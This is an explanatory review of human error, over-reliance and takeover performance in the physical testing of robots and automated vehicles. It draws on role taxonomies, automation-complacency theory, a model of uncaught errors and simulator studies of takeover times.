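# Human error and over-reliance in the physical testing of robots and automated vehicles

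## People's roles around robots and self-driving vehicles, and the stages of testing

Robots and automated vehicles work among people who drive, supervise, advise, repair or pass by them, and a mistake by one of these people can injure someone within seconds. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old employee who adjusted a sensor in a robot cell in March 2018 and had the operator restart the machines. The employee watched two uneventful cycles and stepped in during the third, when a robot came down and killed the employee.

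An embodied AI system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world under software control. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, inspection drones and care robots. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) place these machines in the overlap between two older categories, classical robots (many of which have a body but little autonomy) and AI agents such as chatbots (which reason but have no body). They concede that the term is partly a marketing label for recent robotics. The label matters little to a person standing nearby, because an arm repeating a fixed program can strike as hard as one running a learned model.

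*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an engineering congress, makes the point that errors do damage faster in these machines than in office software. A person can usually ignore a poor recommendation on a screen, but a wrong command to a car or a robot arm becomes motion. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in every second that a person takes to notice the problem. The machine may make an error that the person fails to catch, or the person may make one that the machine carries out.

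### Six roles and the bystander

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, sorts people's work around these systems into six roles according to what the person has to do. Each role has an on-site and a remote version. Koopman considers it the wrong question to ask whether a robotaxi's remote worker is a "driver" or an "assistant", as public debate tends to do.

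An operator runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering. The driver of an ordinary car is an operator, and so is someone who steers a car from an office, which is called remote driving or teleoperation. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a robot operator, an engineer who was controlling a humanoid with a handheld remote.

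A supervisor may touch nothing for hours but must watch the machine continuously and step in when it is about to err, whether or not it signals for help. People do this badly when the machine rarely errs. A driver using a lane-following feature is a supervisor, and so is a worker who watches a robot arm with an emergency stop within reach. In Koopman's scheme, a test operator, the trained person who watches over a machine under test, is a supervisor despite the title. Companies also call this person a safety driver or safety monitor.

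A decision-maker, by contrast, waits for the machine to request a decision. A robotaxi may send a remote worker a query about whether a traffic light is red or whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus, and a factory robot may need someone's approval before it picks up a hazardous tool. The decision-maker becomes a responder when the machine meets a problem that nobody planned for and the person has to work out what to do. A robotaxi responder may plan a way out for a stuck car, talk to the police, or find out after a crash whether someone is trapped underneath. A technician who walks into a warehouse aisle to free a jammed robot does the same job on a smaller scale.

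Standby staff are on call to take up any of these roles, for instance in a remote operations centre for robotaxis or on the floor of a plant that runs several robots. They have to stay alert enough to respond in the time the situation allows. Maintainers, such as the mechanic at a robotaxi depot or the employee who adjusted the sensor in 2018, charge, clean, calibrate and repair the machines.

Only the decision-maker's duty is in dispute. In a 2023 best practice, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of technology companies, says that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions". According to Koopman, the robotaxi industry concludes that its remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. Koopman disagrees, arguing that there is no reason to ask a remote assistant unless the reply can change what the vehicle does, in which case a careless reply can cause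 a crash.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only make recommendations, which the driving system can accept or reject, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. This check probably stops some bad advice, but it cannot stop all of it, because the vehicle requests advice in situations that its driving system handles poorly. Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the vehicles themselves, and the same article reports five collisions after they took control.

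The industry's position may be shifting. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) published voluntary guidance on how companies should train, qualify and periodically retrain remote assistants, and its executive director said the human factors it covers contribute to safe operation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assistant's mistakes do not affect safety.

Koopman's list covers people with a job to do, so it leaves out bystanders such as pedestrians, cyclists, shoppers near a delivery robot, and workers who cross a warehouse aisle. Bystanders have no training, have accepted no duty, and often cannot tell what the machine has detected. Passengers are in a similar position, although they can create work for others. Koopman mentions, for example, companies that hire gig workers to close robotaxi doors that riders left ajar.

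### Who must watch and who must act

The engineering body SAE International divides road vehicle automation into six levels. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road safety regulator, explains who watches the road at each level and who acts when something goes wrong, both of which bear on human error.

- **Levels 0 to 2:** the driver drives and monitors. At Level 2 (partial automation) the vehicle steers and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road and remains responsible.
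- **Level 3 (conditional automation):** the system drives under set conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when asked.
- **Levels 4 and 5:** the system drives and needs no human driver, at Level 4 only within limits and at Level 5 everywhere.

A system that performs the whole driving task while active, at Levels 3 to 5, is an automated driving system (ADS).

Under iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international version of the SAE standard, a Level 3 ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests help. The user then resumes driving or brings the car to a safe stop. If the user never responds, the vehicle may resort to a crude measure such as stopping in its lane. The user must also act without a request when a fault is obvious from the driver's seat, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4, the system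 has to reach a safe stop by itself.

The levels describe what designers expect people to do, which is not always what people do. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control but still has the role of driver. This rule works for assigning duties, but testers can't use it to tell how people will behave. A level also doesn't determine which people a vehicle needs. A Level 4 robotaxi may have a supervisor on board during testing, remote decision-makers in service and a standby crew throughout. Koopman therefore keeps the six roles separate from the SAE levels.

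### Words for what goes wrong

Over-reliance means depending on a machine more than its actual performance warrants. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called this misuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Foreseeable misuse is broader and covers any use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a worker who climbs over a barrier to save time is misusing the robot cell but does not necessarily trust the robot too much.

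Disuse is the opposite failure, when people neglect or switch off automation that would help them. Parasuraman and Riley trace it largely to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rare the hazard is. Suppose a warning catches 99% of hazards and sounds wrongly in 1% of safe moments. If one moment in a thousand is hazardous, about ten of every eleven warnings will be false, and a driver may understandably learn to ignore them.

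Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A person may trust a system but not use it because they lack time or because switching it on takes too much effort. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to watch what people do to measure reliance. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how reliable it is.

Handover is the transfer of control between machine and person, in either direction. Robotics researchers also use the word for passing an object. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) defines the physical exchange as starting when the receiver first touches the object and ending when the giver fully releases it. In a takeover, a person resumes control, whether or not the machine requested it. Takeover time is the time from the machine's request to the person's first deliberate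 control input, and the time budget is the time from that request to the moment the machine stops controlling the vehicle. Disengagement is the switch from automated to manual control, which either the person or the machine can start.

The minimal risk condition is the stable state that a machine reaches when it cannot continue safely. For a car, the SAE standard defines this as a stopped condition, on the road shoulder if possible. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. The right response may then be to keep holding, back away slowly or set the load down, and whoever presses the emergency stop needs to know which response is right.

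### Six stages of testing

Developers cannot responsibly wait for these problems to appear on a public road or in a busy factory. Yang and colleagues describe a staged evaluation in which realism, exposure and possible harm increase with each stage. Each advance requires evidence that the safety claim still holds under the harsher conditions.

1. In **specification and formal analysis**, engineers write down what the machine must do and under which conditions, and where they can they prove properties mathematically, such as a limit on an arm's speed.
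2. **Offline model evaluation** runs the AI model on stored data. Its outputs move nothing, so a wrong answer has no effect on what the model receives next.
3. **Simulation** closes that loop. A virtual machine acts, a virtual world responds, and engineers can vary people, lighting and communication delays cheaply.
4. **Software- or hardware-in-the-loop testing** connects the real code or the real controller to a simulated world, which brings out timing faults.
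5. **Controlled physical evaluation** puts the whole machine on a test track or in a laboratory.
6. A **bounded pilot deployment** puts it into real service, within limits on place, task or supervision.

The table below shows the survey's ratings of what each stage covers. "Main" means primary coverage, "part" means supporting or partial coverage, and a dash means none.

| Stage | Requirements | Model behaviour | Closed loop | Timing and integration | Physical interaction | Field exposure |
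|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and formal analysis | main | part | part | part | – | – |
| Offline model evaluation | part | main | – | part | – | – |
| Simulation and digital twins | part | main | main | part | part | – |
| Software or hardware in the loop | part | part | main | main | part | – |
| Controlled physical evaluation | part | part | main | main | main | – |
| Bounded pilot deployment | part | part | main | main | main | main |

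Human behaviour falls under several columns instead of having its own. The requirements determine who must take over, timing determines whether they can, and physical interaction determines who gets hurt. Simulation covers people only as well as its model of human behaviour, which engineers have to check against real outcomes. Evidence about one part of a system also does not automatically apply to another. As Yang and colleagues note, a well-calibrated perception model does not establish that anyone will intervene in time.

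Testing also returns to earlier stages. After a failure on the track, engineers should go back to the simulator with a new scenario. They should also retest things that worked before in light of what they observe in a pilot trial.

### The person as subject and as safeguard

In some physical tests, the person is part of what testers measure. For example, a volunteer reads in a Level 3 car until it requests a takeover, and the testers record the takeover time and how well the volunteer then drives. In other tests, the person is there to protect everyone else, like a test operator on a public road. Some road trials do both by studying the attention of the person who keeps the trial safe.

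Confusing these functions distorts results. If a test operator brakes just before a collision, the log shows no collision, but the software alone might have crashed. Yang and colleagues propose counting a safe-success rate:

safe-success rate = trials in which the machine completes the task without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials

A robot that completes 90 of 100 deliveries but dangerously strikes someone during 6 of those 90 scores 84%, because those 6 don't count as successes. The survey also asks evaluators to report how much human intervention a result required, and warns that remote control, resets and other human help may go unreported in demonstrations.

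Safeguarding a test carries its own risks. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch analysis of US workplace safety data, which found that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox recorded dozens of injuries to test drivers in 2025. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the injuries included sprains and whiplash. The data are incomplete because the reporting rules are narrow. At the Chinese demonstration that Khaama Press describes, the humanoid kicked the controller out of the engineer's hands. Nobody was injured, but the engineer responsible for the robot could not stop it with the remote until recovering the device soon afterwards.

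Yang and colleagues point out that an emergency button gives little protection when the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it. For many collisions and losses of balance, any human response is too slow, so automatic protection on the machine has to act first.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study how often and why people fail in these roles. In simulators and on test tracks, they can control how long drivers have to react and repeat the same emergency with many drivers, but participants know they are in an experiment. In laboratory studies, they can have a robot deliberately give wrong guidance and count how many people follow it. Road trials and observation of ordinary drivers capture real traffic but few emergencies. Crash investigations reconstruct individual failures in detail but leave out drivers who caught the error in time. Incident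 and workplace records cover many more events in much less detail, and they seldom include the uneventful hours needed to calculate a rate. Tesla, for example, does not disclose how often its remote operators step in, as UA.News notes, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five collisions is a high number.

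## Theory of why people stop checking reliable machines

The standard explanation for why a trained person misses an error in plain view is older than self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators watched automatic controllers and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate.

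Besides misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley describe a failure they call abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how well the remaining people can do their part, so the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's inattention may stem from a decision someone else made years earlier.

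### Skills that fade without use

According to Bainbridge, physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how hard and when to act. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched the machine for a long time may therefore perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The machine usually needs help when something has gone wrong, so the person has to be more skilled than average when they are out of practice.

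Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of workers who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen with cars. If so, drivers who learned in automated cars should be worse at taking over than drivers with years of manual experience, even when both are fully alert.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. This is a problem for a company that expects to spend less on supervision as its machine improves.

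### Vigilance and rare errors

Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This effect, called vigilance decline, implies that people miss more errors the longer they watch, whatever they think of the machine. The half-hour figure may not fit driving exactly, because more happens on a road than on a control panel, but a supervisor looking for machine errors may still see almost none.

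Bainbridge concludes that an alarm has to monitor the machine, but this leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Rarity alone also makes people more likely to overlook what they are searching for, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites evidence of this from medical imaging, baggage screening and road hazard detection, and notes that the effect tends to grow as the target becomes rarer. In the paper's experiments, people responded to a hazard in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained one, and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. The two experiments differed in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

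Breaks during testing should help against vigilance decline, but even a rested supervisor in the first minute of a shift may overlook an error that almost never occurs.

### Out of the loop

A person can notice a fault immediately and still respond badly. To choose the right action, they need situation awareness, a grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge, who calls this working storage, says that operators keep in mind predictions and decisions about the process instead of raw readings, and that these take time to build up. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

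Someone who has not been controlling the machine lacks a full picture of what is happening around it, a condition researchers call being out of the loop. A driver who looks up from a phone may see the stopped lorry ahead but not know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane. Simulator experiments have measured how long drivers need to take over, but taking the wheel quickly does not prove that a driver understands the traffic.

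An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, so the operator may see nothing unusual until the controller can no longer compensate. For example, a lane-keeping system might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre and keep the car straight until the tyre gives way. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge also sorts failures by how fast they develop. People can handle a fault if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A fault that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Partial automation in cars fits this advice poorly because it leaves the driver to handle some failures within seconds.

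### Trust and reliance

None of these mechanisms depends on what the person thinks of the machine. Lee and See add the person's view of it, using a general theory of behaviour in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action, so other influences can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

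Reliance depends partly on self-confidence. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to choose manual control, and those who doubt their own ability tend to leave the machine on. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. People may also rely on a machine they know is faulty, because they have learned where the fault lies and can work around it.

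Workload also matters. A warehouse worker may distrust a robot and still walk close beside it because there is no time to wait. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a paper about language models, defines over-reliance as a behaviour but also describes it as the result of excessive trust. That description seems too narrow for physical work, because this worker relies on the robot too much despite distrusting it. A warning poster about the robot's faults would probably not change this behaviour.

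Trust can also seem better calibrated than it is. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes, and from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right time. A driver whose trust is about right on average may trust the car too much at roadworks and too little on an open motorway, and a single questionnaire score would not show either error.

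Trust and reliance reinforce each other. People who rely on a machine see it work, so their trust grows. They then check it less, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. People who distrust a machine and leave it off learn little about it, so their distrust can persist even after engineers fix its faults. As a result, two people with slightly different first impressions may end up at opposite extremes of trust.

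A fault reduces trust, which then recovers gradually. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, an equation with this kind of delayed response accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Predictability matters as much as size, since a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. On this account, people would check a machine most carefully soon after it fails and less carefully the longer it runs without trouble, so their checking would have plenty of time to decline if failures were months apart.

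### Whether checking less is a mistake

Investigators often call this behaviour complacency. The researchers Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's aviation safety article *Complacency*, object that the word blames the operator for what may be poor design. Lee and See report Moray's further argument that an operator who checks less may have found the best balance between the effort of checking and the probability of a failure. Checking a reliable machine takes attention away from other work, and in the laboratory people missed more automation failures when they had other tasks to do.

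Suppose, using invented numbers, that a glance at the machine takes time and effort worth one cent, and that one glance in 10,000 catches a failure. A sensible person skips the glance if the failure would cost $50, because the glance is then worth only half a cent on average, but looks if the failure would cost $1 million, which makes the glance worth $100.

Rare failures justify checking less only if the possible harm is small enough. This is the main reply to Moray's argument, and it is strong for cars and heavy robots, whose rare failures can kill. The person who decides whether to look may also not be the one who gets hurt. For example, a driver who saves effort by not watching puts much of the risk on pedestrians.

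People also have to estimate the risk from their own experience, which can easily mislead them. If a car makes a serious error once per 10,000 km on average, about 82% of drivers will see none in their first 2,000 km. Railway workers near Doncaster made a similar inference in 2015, according to Aerossurance. They had walked back along an open line without incident earlier in the day, assumed they could do so again after lunch, and had a near miss with a train.

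*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined data on which hazards people missed in road videos with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. Rarity led people to miss even highly dangerous hazards.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best pattern of checking for a flight simulation with one automated task. This pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. People with consistently reliable automation checked less efficiently than this, which counts against the claim that they had found the best balance. But they improved over time, which the paper treats as evidence against complacency too. They may just have been learning a difficult task.

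Checking less is thus sometimes reasonable and sometimes a serious mistake, but recognizing the mistake is not enough to avoid it. A driver who fully accepts the argument about severity still has limited vigilance.

### A model of uncaught errors

What matters to other road users is how often an error gets past both the machine and the person:

uncaught errors per km = machine errors per km × share of errors the person misses

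*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses this product to analyse road tests. It points out that the two factors are not independent, because supervisors find it harder to assure safety as the machine matures. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. The last column gives the largest share of errors the supervisor could miss without exceeding one uncaught error per 100,000 km.

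| Machine errors | Share missed | Uncaught errors | Largest acceptable share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per 100 km | 0.1% | one per 100,000 km | 0.1% |
| one per 1,000 km | 3% | one per about 33,000 km | 1% |
| one per 10,000 km | 10% | one per 100,000 km | 10% |

From the first row to the second, the machine's errors fall to a tenth, but the person misses 30 times as large a share of them, so uncaught errors triple. From the second row to the third, the machine's errors fall to a tenth again, but the share missed only slightly more than triples, so uncaught errors return to their first-row level. In general, a better machine makes the person and machine together less safe whenever the share missed grows by a larger factor than the errors shrink.

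This has a limit, because a supervisor can miss at most 100% of the machine's errors. Once the machine makes less than one error per 100,000 km, the two together are safer than in the first row, even if the supervisor misses every error.

Uncaught errors do not have to become more frequent as the machine improves. If the person missed 0.1%, then 0.5%, then 2% of the machine's errors, they would be a worse supervisor at each step, but uncaught errors would still fall to one per 200,000 km and then one per 500,000 km. Theory gives good reason to expect the share missed to rise but does not establish how steeply, so a developer who cuts back on supervision because the machine has improved is assuming that the share will rise slowly.

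The share missed also combines different failures. In their outline of a safety case, Koopman and Osyk say the supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, and must also manage the failure adequately. The machine's pattern of failures must also suit human supervision. The 3% in the second row could be 2% of errors that the person never notices and about 1% that they notice but handle badly. Better driver monitoring might reduce the unnoticed errors but would do little about the mishandled ones.

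The model also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose developers first eliminate slight drifting within the lane, leaving rare failures to detect pedestrians. The average uncaught error then becomes more dangerous, and total harm could rise even as the number of uncaught errors falls. A fuller model would calculate the product separately for each type of error, multiply it by the expected harm and add up the results. It would also include the harm people do when they override a machine that was right.

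### Data that would test the curve

Researchers would need to measure the share of machine errors that supervisors miss at several error rates, with the same task and similar supervisors. They would have to count the errors that supervisors caught and the ones they missed without consequences, as well as those that led to crashes. To find the misses without consequences, they would have to review recordings of uneventful driving. When a supervisor brakes early, engineers would have to replay the scene in simulation to estimate whether the machine would have erred.

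Ideally, researchers would assign supervisors at random to more and less reliable versions of the software. In an ordinary development programme, the software improves while the supervisors gain experience and perhaps get bored, so these effects are hard to separate using the record of test operators alone.

The distances are large but feasible for a big fleet. Over a million kilometres with each machine in the table, the middle one would produce about 30 uncaught errors and the others about 10 each. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. To show with 95% confidence that a pair has fewer than one uncaught error per 100,000 km, a company would need to test it for about 300,000 km without one.

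A simulator is cheaper, and researchers can insert errors without endangering anyone, but it is hard to make the errors rare enough. At 100 km/h, a machine that errs once per 10,000 km errs once in 100 hours. A volunteer who meets an error in a one-hour session has had at most an hour to get used to the machine, so the experiment probably understates how much an experienced user would miss. Bainbridge considered it a mistake to add false failures to a real system to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system.

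## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking back control

The classic evidence that people stop checking a machine that performs consistently comes from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked people to keep a target centred and move fuel between tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges. The software usually corrected a gauge that drifted out of range, but when it failed to, the person had to notice and press a key.

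*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design used with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. One group had software of constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 for half the group and 9 for the other half. The other group's software alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

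The two groups did about equally well in the first block. After that, people with the variable software detected significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up. Both groups steered and managed fuel about equally well, so the constant group had not simply shifted its effort to those tasks.

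Within the constant group, people with the better software did not differ significantly from those with the worse software. Consistency therefore seems to have mattered more than reliability, at least when reliability was between 56% and 88%. This does not fully fit the idea that people miss more errors as a machine improves. But even the better software failed twice in ten minutes, so the experiment does not show what happens when errors are rare.

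People detected failures very efficiently when they had only the gauges to watch, whether or not the software's reliability varied. A driver may therefore supervise well for a while with nothing else to do, but not while using a phone. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

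### The steps of a takeover

In the flight simulation, people only had to press a key. A driver who takes over from a Level 3 car has more to do:

1. The system detects a limit, such as missing lane markings or a crashed car ahead.
2. It requests a takeover with a sound, a light or a vibration.
3. The driver looks up from a book or screen and finds the road.
4. The driver's hands return to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
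5. The driver makes a first deliberate input.
6. The driver completes the manoeuvre and brings the car under stable control.

Takeover time runs from step 2 to step 5. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, count an input as deliberate if it turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. Smaller movements only steady the car. Other researchers stop timing when the driver presses a button or touches the wheel, which can give a shorter takeover time for the same driver.

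Researchers have paid less attention to the sixth step. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* treats it as a separate quantity, stabilization time. Takeover time alone would not show that a driver who braked two seconds after the request was still weaving several seconds later.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. Average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments, and the mean of these averages is 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

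These figures originally come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 520 group averages from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each figure is a group average, so some individuals were faster than the lowest figure or slower than the highest. Zhang and colleagues also counted a button press as a takeover, but the newer review's stricter definition does not.

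The extreme times partly reflect differences between the tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, averaging 0.87 seconds, people only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position.

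To separate the influences on takeover time, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Their baseline is a Level 3 car that requests a takeover by sound when a collision is imminent. The driver has been looking at something that is not handheld, such as a mounted screen, and does not have to consider other traffic. The table shows the estimated average when one of these conditions changes. The distances assume a speed of 120 km/h.

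| Change from the baseline | Average takeover time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s | 72 m |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s | 54 m |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 s | 60 m |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 65 m |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s | 86 m |
| No sound | 2.66 s | 89 m |
| Task on a handheld device | 2.71 s | 90 m |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s | 92 m |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 114 m |

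The effects multiply in this model. A handheld device lengthens the average takeover time by 26% and other road users lengthen it by 20%, so the two together lengthen it by 51%, to about 3.25 seconds.

Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence of cause because the researchers changed only one thing. In these comparisons, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay may therefore come from putting the device down and moving the arms back. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

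The evidence on alerts is less clear. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request, but five or fewer studies made each comparison. In one experiment included by Liang and colleagues, drivers who were watching a video responded 2.42 seconds after a visual request, 2.23 seconds after a sound and 1.95 seconds after all three kinds of alert together. The benefit of sound probably depends on how many drivers would otherwise miss the visual request. Making an audible alert more elaborate seems to save little time.

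Traffic slows drivers because they have to look around before they act. In another experiment in the review, young drivers without a secondary task took 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers were about as fast. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when they could wait.

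### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers taking a few seconds and a minority taking much longer. A time budget equal to the average would run out before many drivers had responded.

Liang and colleagues list a group of older drivers who had been reading and faced no urgent hazard. These drivers took an average of 4.33 seconds to make a deliberate input after a takeover request, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, the share who would still not have made a deliberate input is about 42% at 4.33 seconds, 8% at 7 seconds, and 1% at 10 seconds. If a million cars each requested a takeover every week, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 drivers a week taking longer than 10 seconds.

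Some of these drivers would have acted sooner with a shorter time budget, so the percentages are probably too high for an emergency. On the other hand, a driver who first steers after 6.9 seconds of a 7-second budget has a tenth of a second left for the manoeuvre. Published averages also omit people who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues note, and these people matter most for safety.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without time pressure, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Its 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to resume control. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, or about 60 to 800 metres of road.

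Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, estimate that the lack of time pressure delayed drivers by a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what they were doing. The driver who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long, but a designer who sees only the response cannot tell whether a driver needed the time or was not hurrying. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers recommend that designers consider the whole range of times instead of only the average.

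### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

Drivers may take over quickly simply because they have little time to avoid a crash. Gold and colleagues tested this in a moving-base simulator at BMW, with 32 employees who played a demanding visual search game while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. They told the participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it requested a takeover. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved to reveal a crash in the lane, and the system sounded an alarm. Half the participants had 5 seconds (about 167 metres) before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had 7 seconds (about 233 metres). A second group drove the same route manually, without an alarm.

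With 5 seconds to take back control, drivers braked after 2.06 seconds on average or steered after 2.27 seconds. With 7 seconds, they braked after 3.10 seconds or steered after 3.65 seconds. They spent part of the two extra seconds deciding and part on a gentler, earlier lane change. Drivers braked more when they had only 5 seconds, and three of them stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

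Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, but if a car had been in the blind spot, a successful takeover could have ended in a collision.

The drivers who took over also handled the car more roughly than the manual drivers. Their average peak acceleration, a measure of how hard they braked or swerved, was 6.81 m/s² with the 5-second budget, against 2.89 m/s² for manual drivers with the same warning distance. With 7 seconds, it was 5.67 m/s² against 1.78 m/s². Drivers with 7 seconds to take over were rougher even than manual drivers with 5 seconds. This is good evidence that time to act does not replace knowledge of the traffic, although the comparison group had only 13 people after exclusions.

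In the simulator study *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of drivers' decisions separately from the quality of their steering. They first asked 315 people how much they would value or regret outcomes such as avoiding a collision or saving time, then tested how well drivers' choices matched those values when an imperfect system offered advice. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, they chose close to the best option. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as always swerving to avoid a collision whatever the system advised.

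Caution is often sensible, but a driver who always swerves may hit someone in the next lane. The researchers also tried voice alerts that became more urgent as people's choices got worse. Decisions improved and mental effort rose somewhat, but only eight people took part. Four more tried a version with added visual cues, too few to show whether the cues helped.

### Budgets that fit the driver

Seven seconds is a common budget in experiments with distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed number can suit everyone, and propose a rule:

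time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The designer adds the buffer to allow time for the manoeuvre itself, to cover errors in the prediction and to keep the driver from panicking. The car would predict takeover time using cameras that track the driver's gaze, sensors on the wheel and pedals, and its own data on the traffic, and would then time the takeover request accordingly.

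To estimate the buffer, Liang and colleagues took ten experiments that recommended a time budget and subtracted the drivers' typical takeover time from each recommendation. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The earlier model predicts that a driver using a handheld device in traffic will take 3.25 seconds, so with the buffer added, that driver would need a request about 9.25 seconds ahead. At 120 km/h, the car travels 308 metres in that time, so it has to detect the problem from that far away. If its sensors cannot, it will have to drive more slowly or handle the problem itself.

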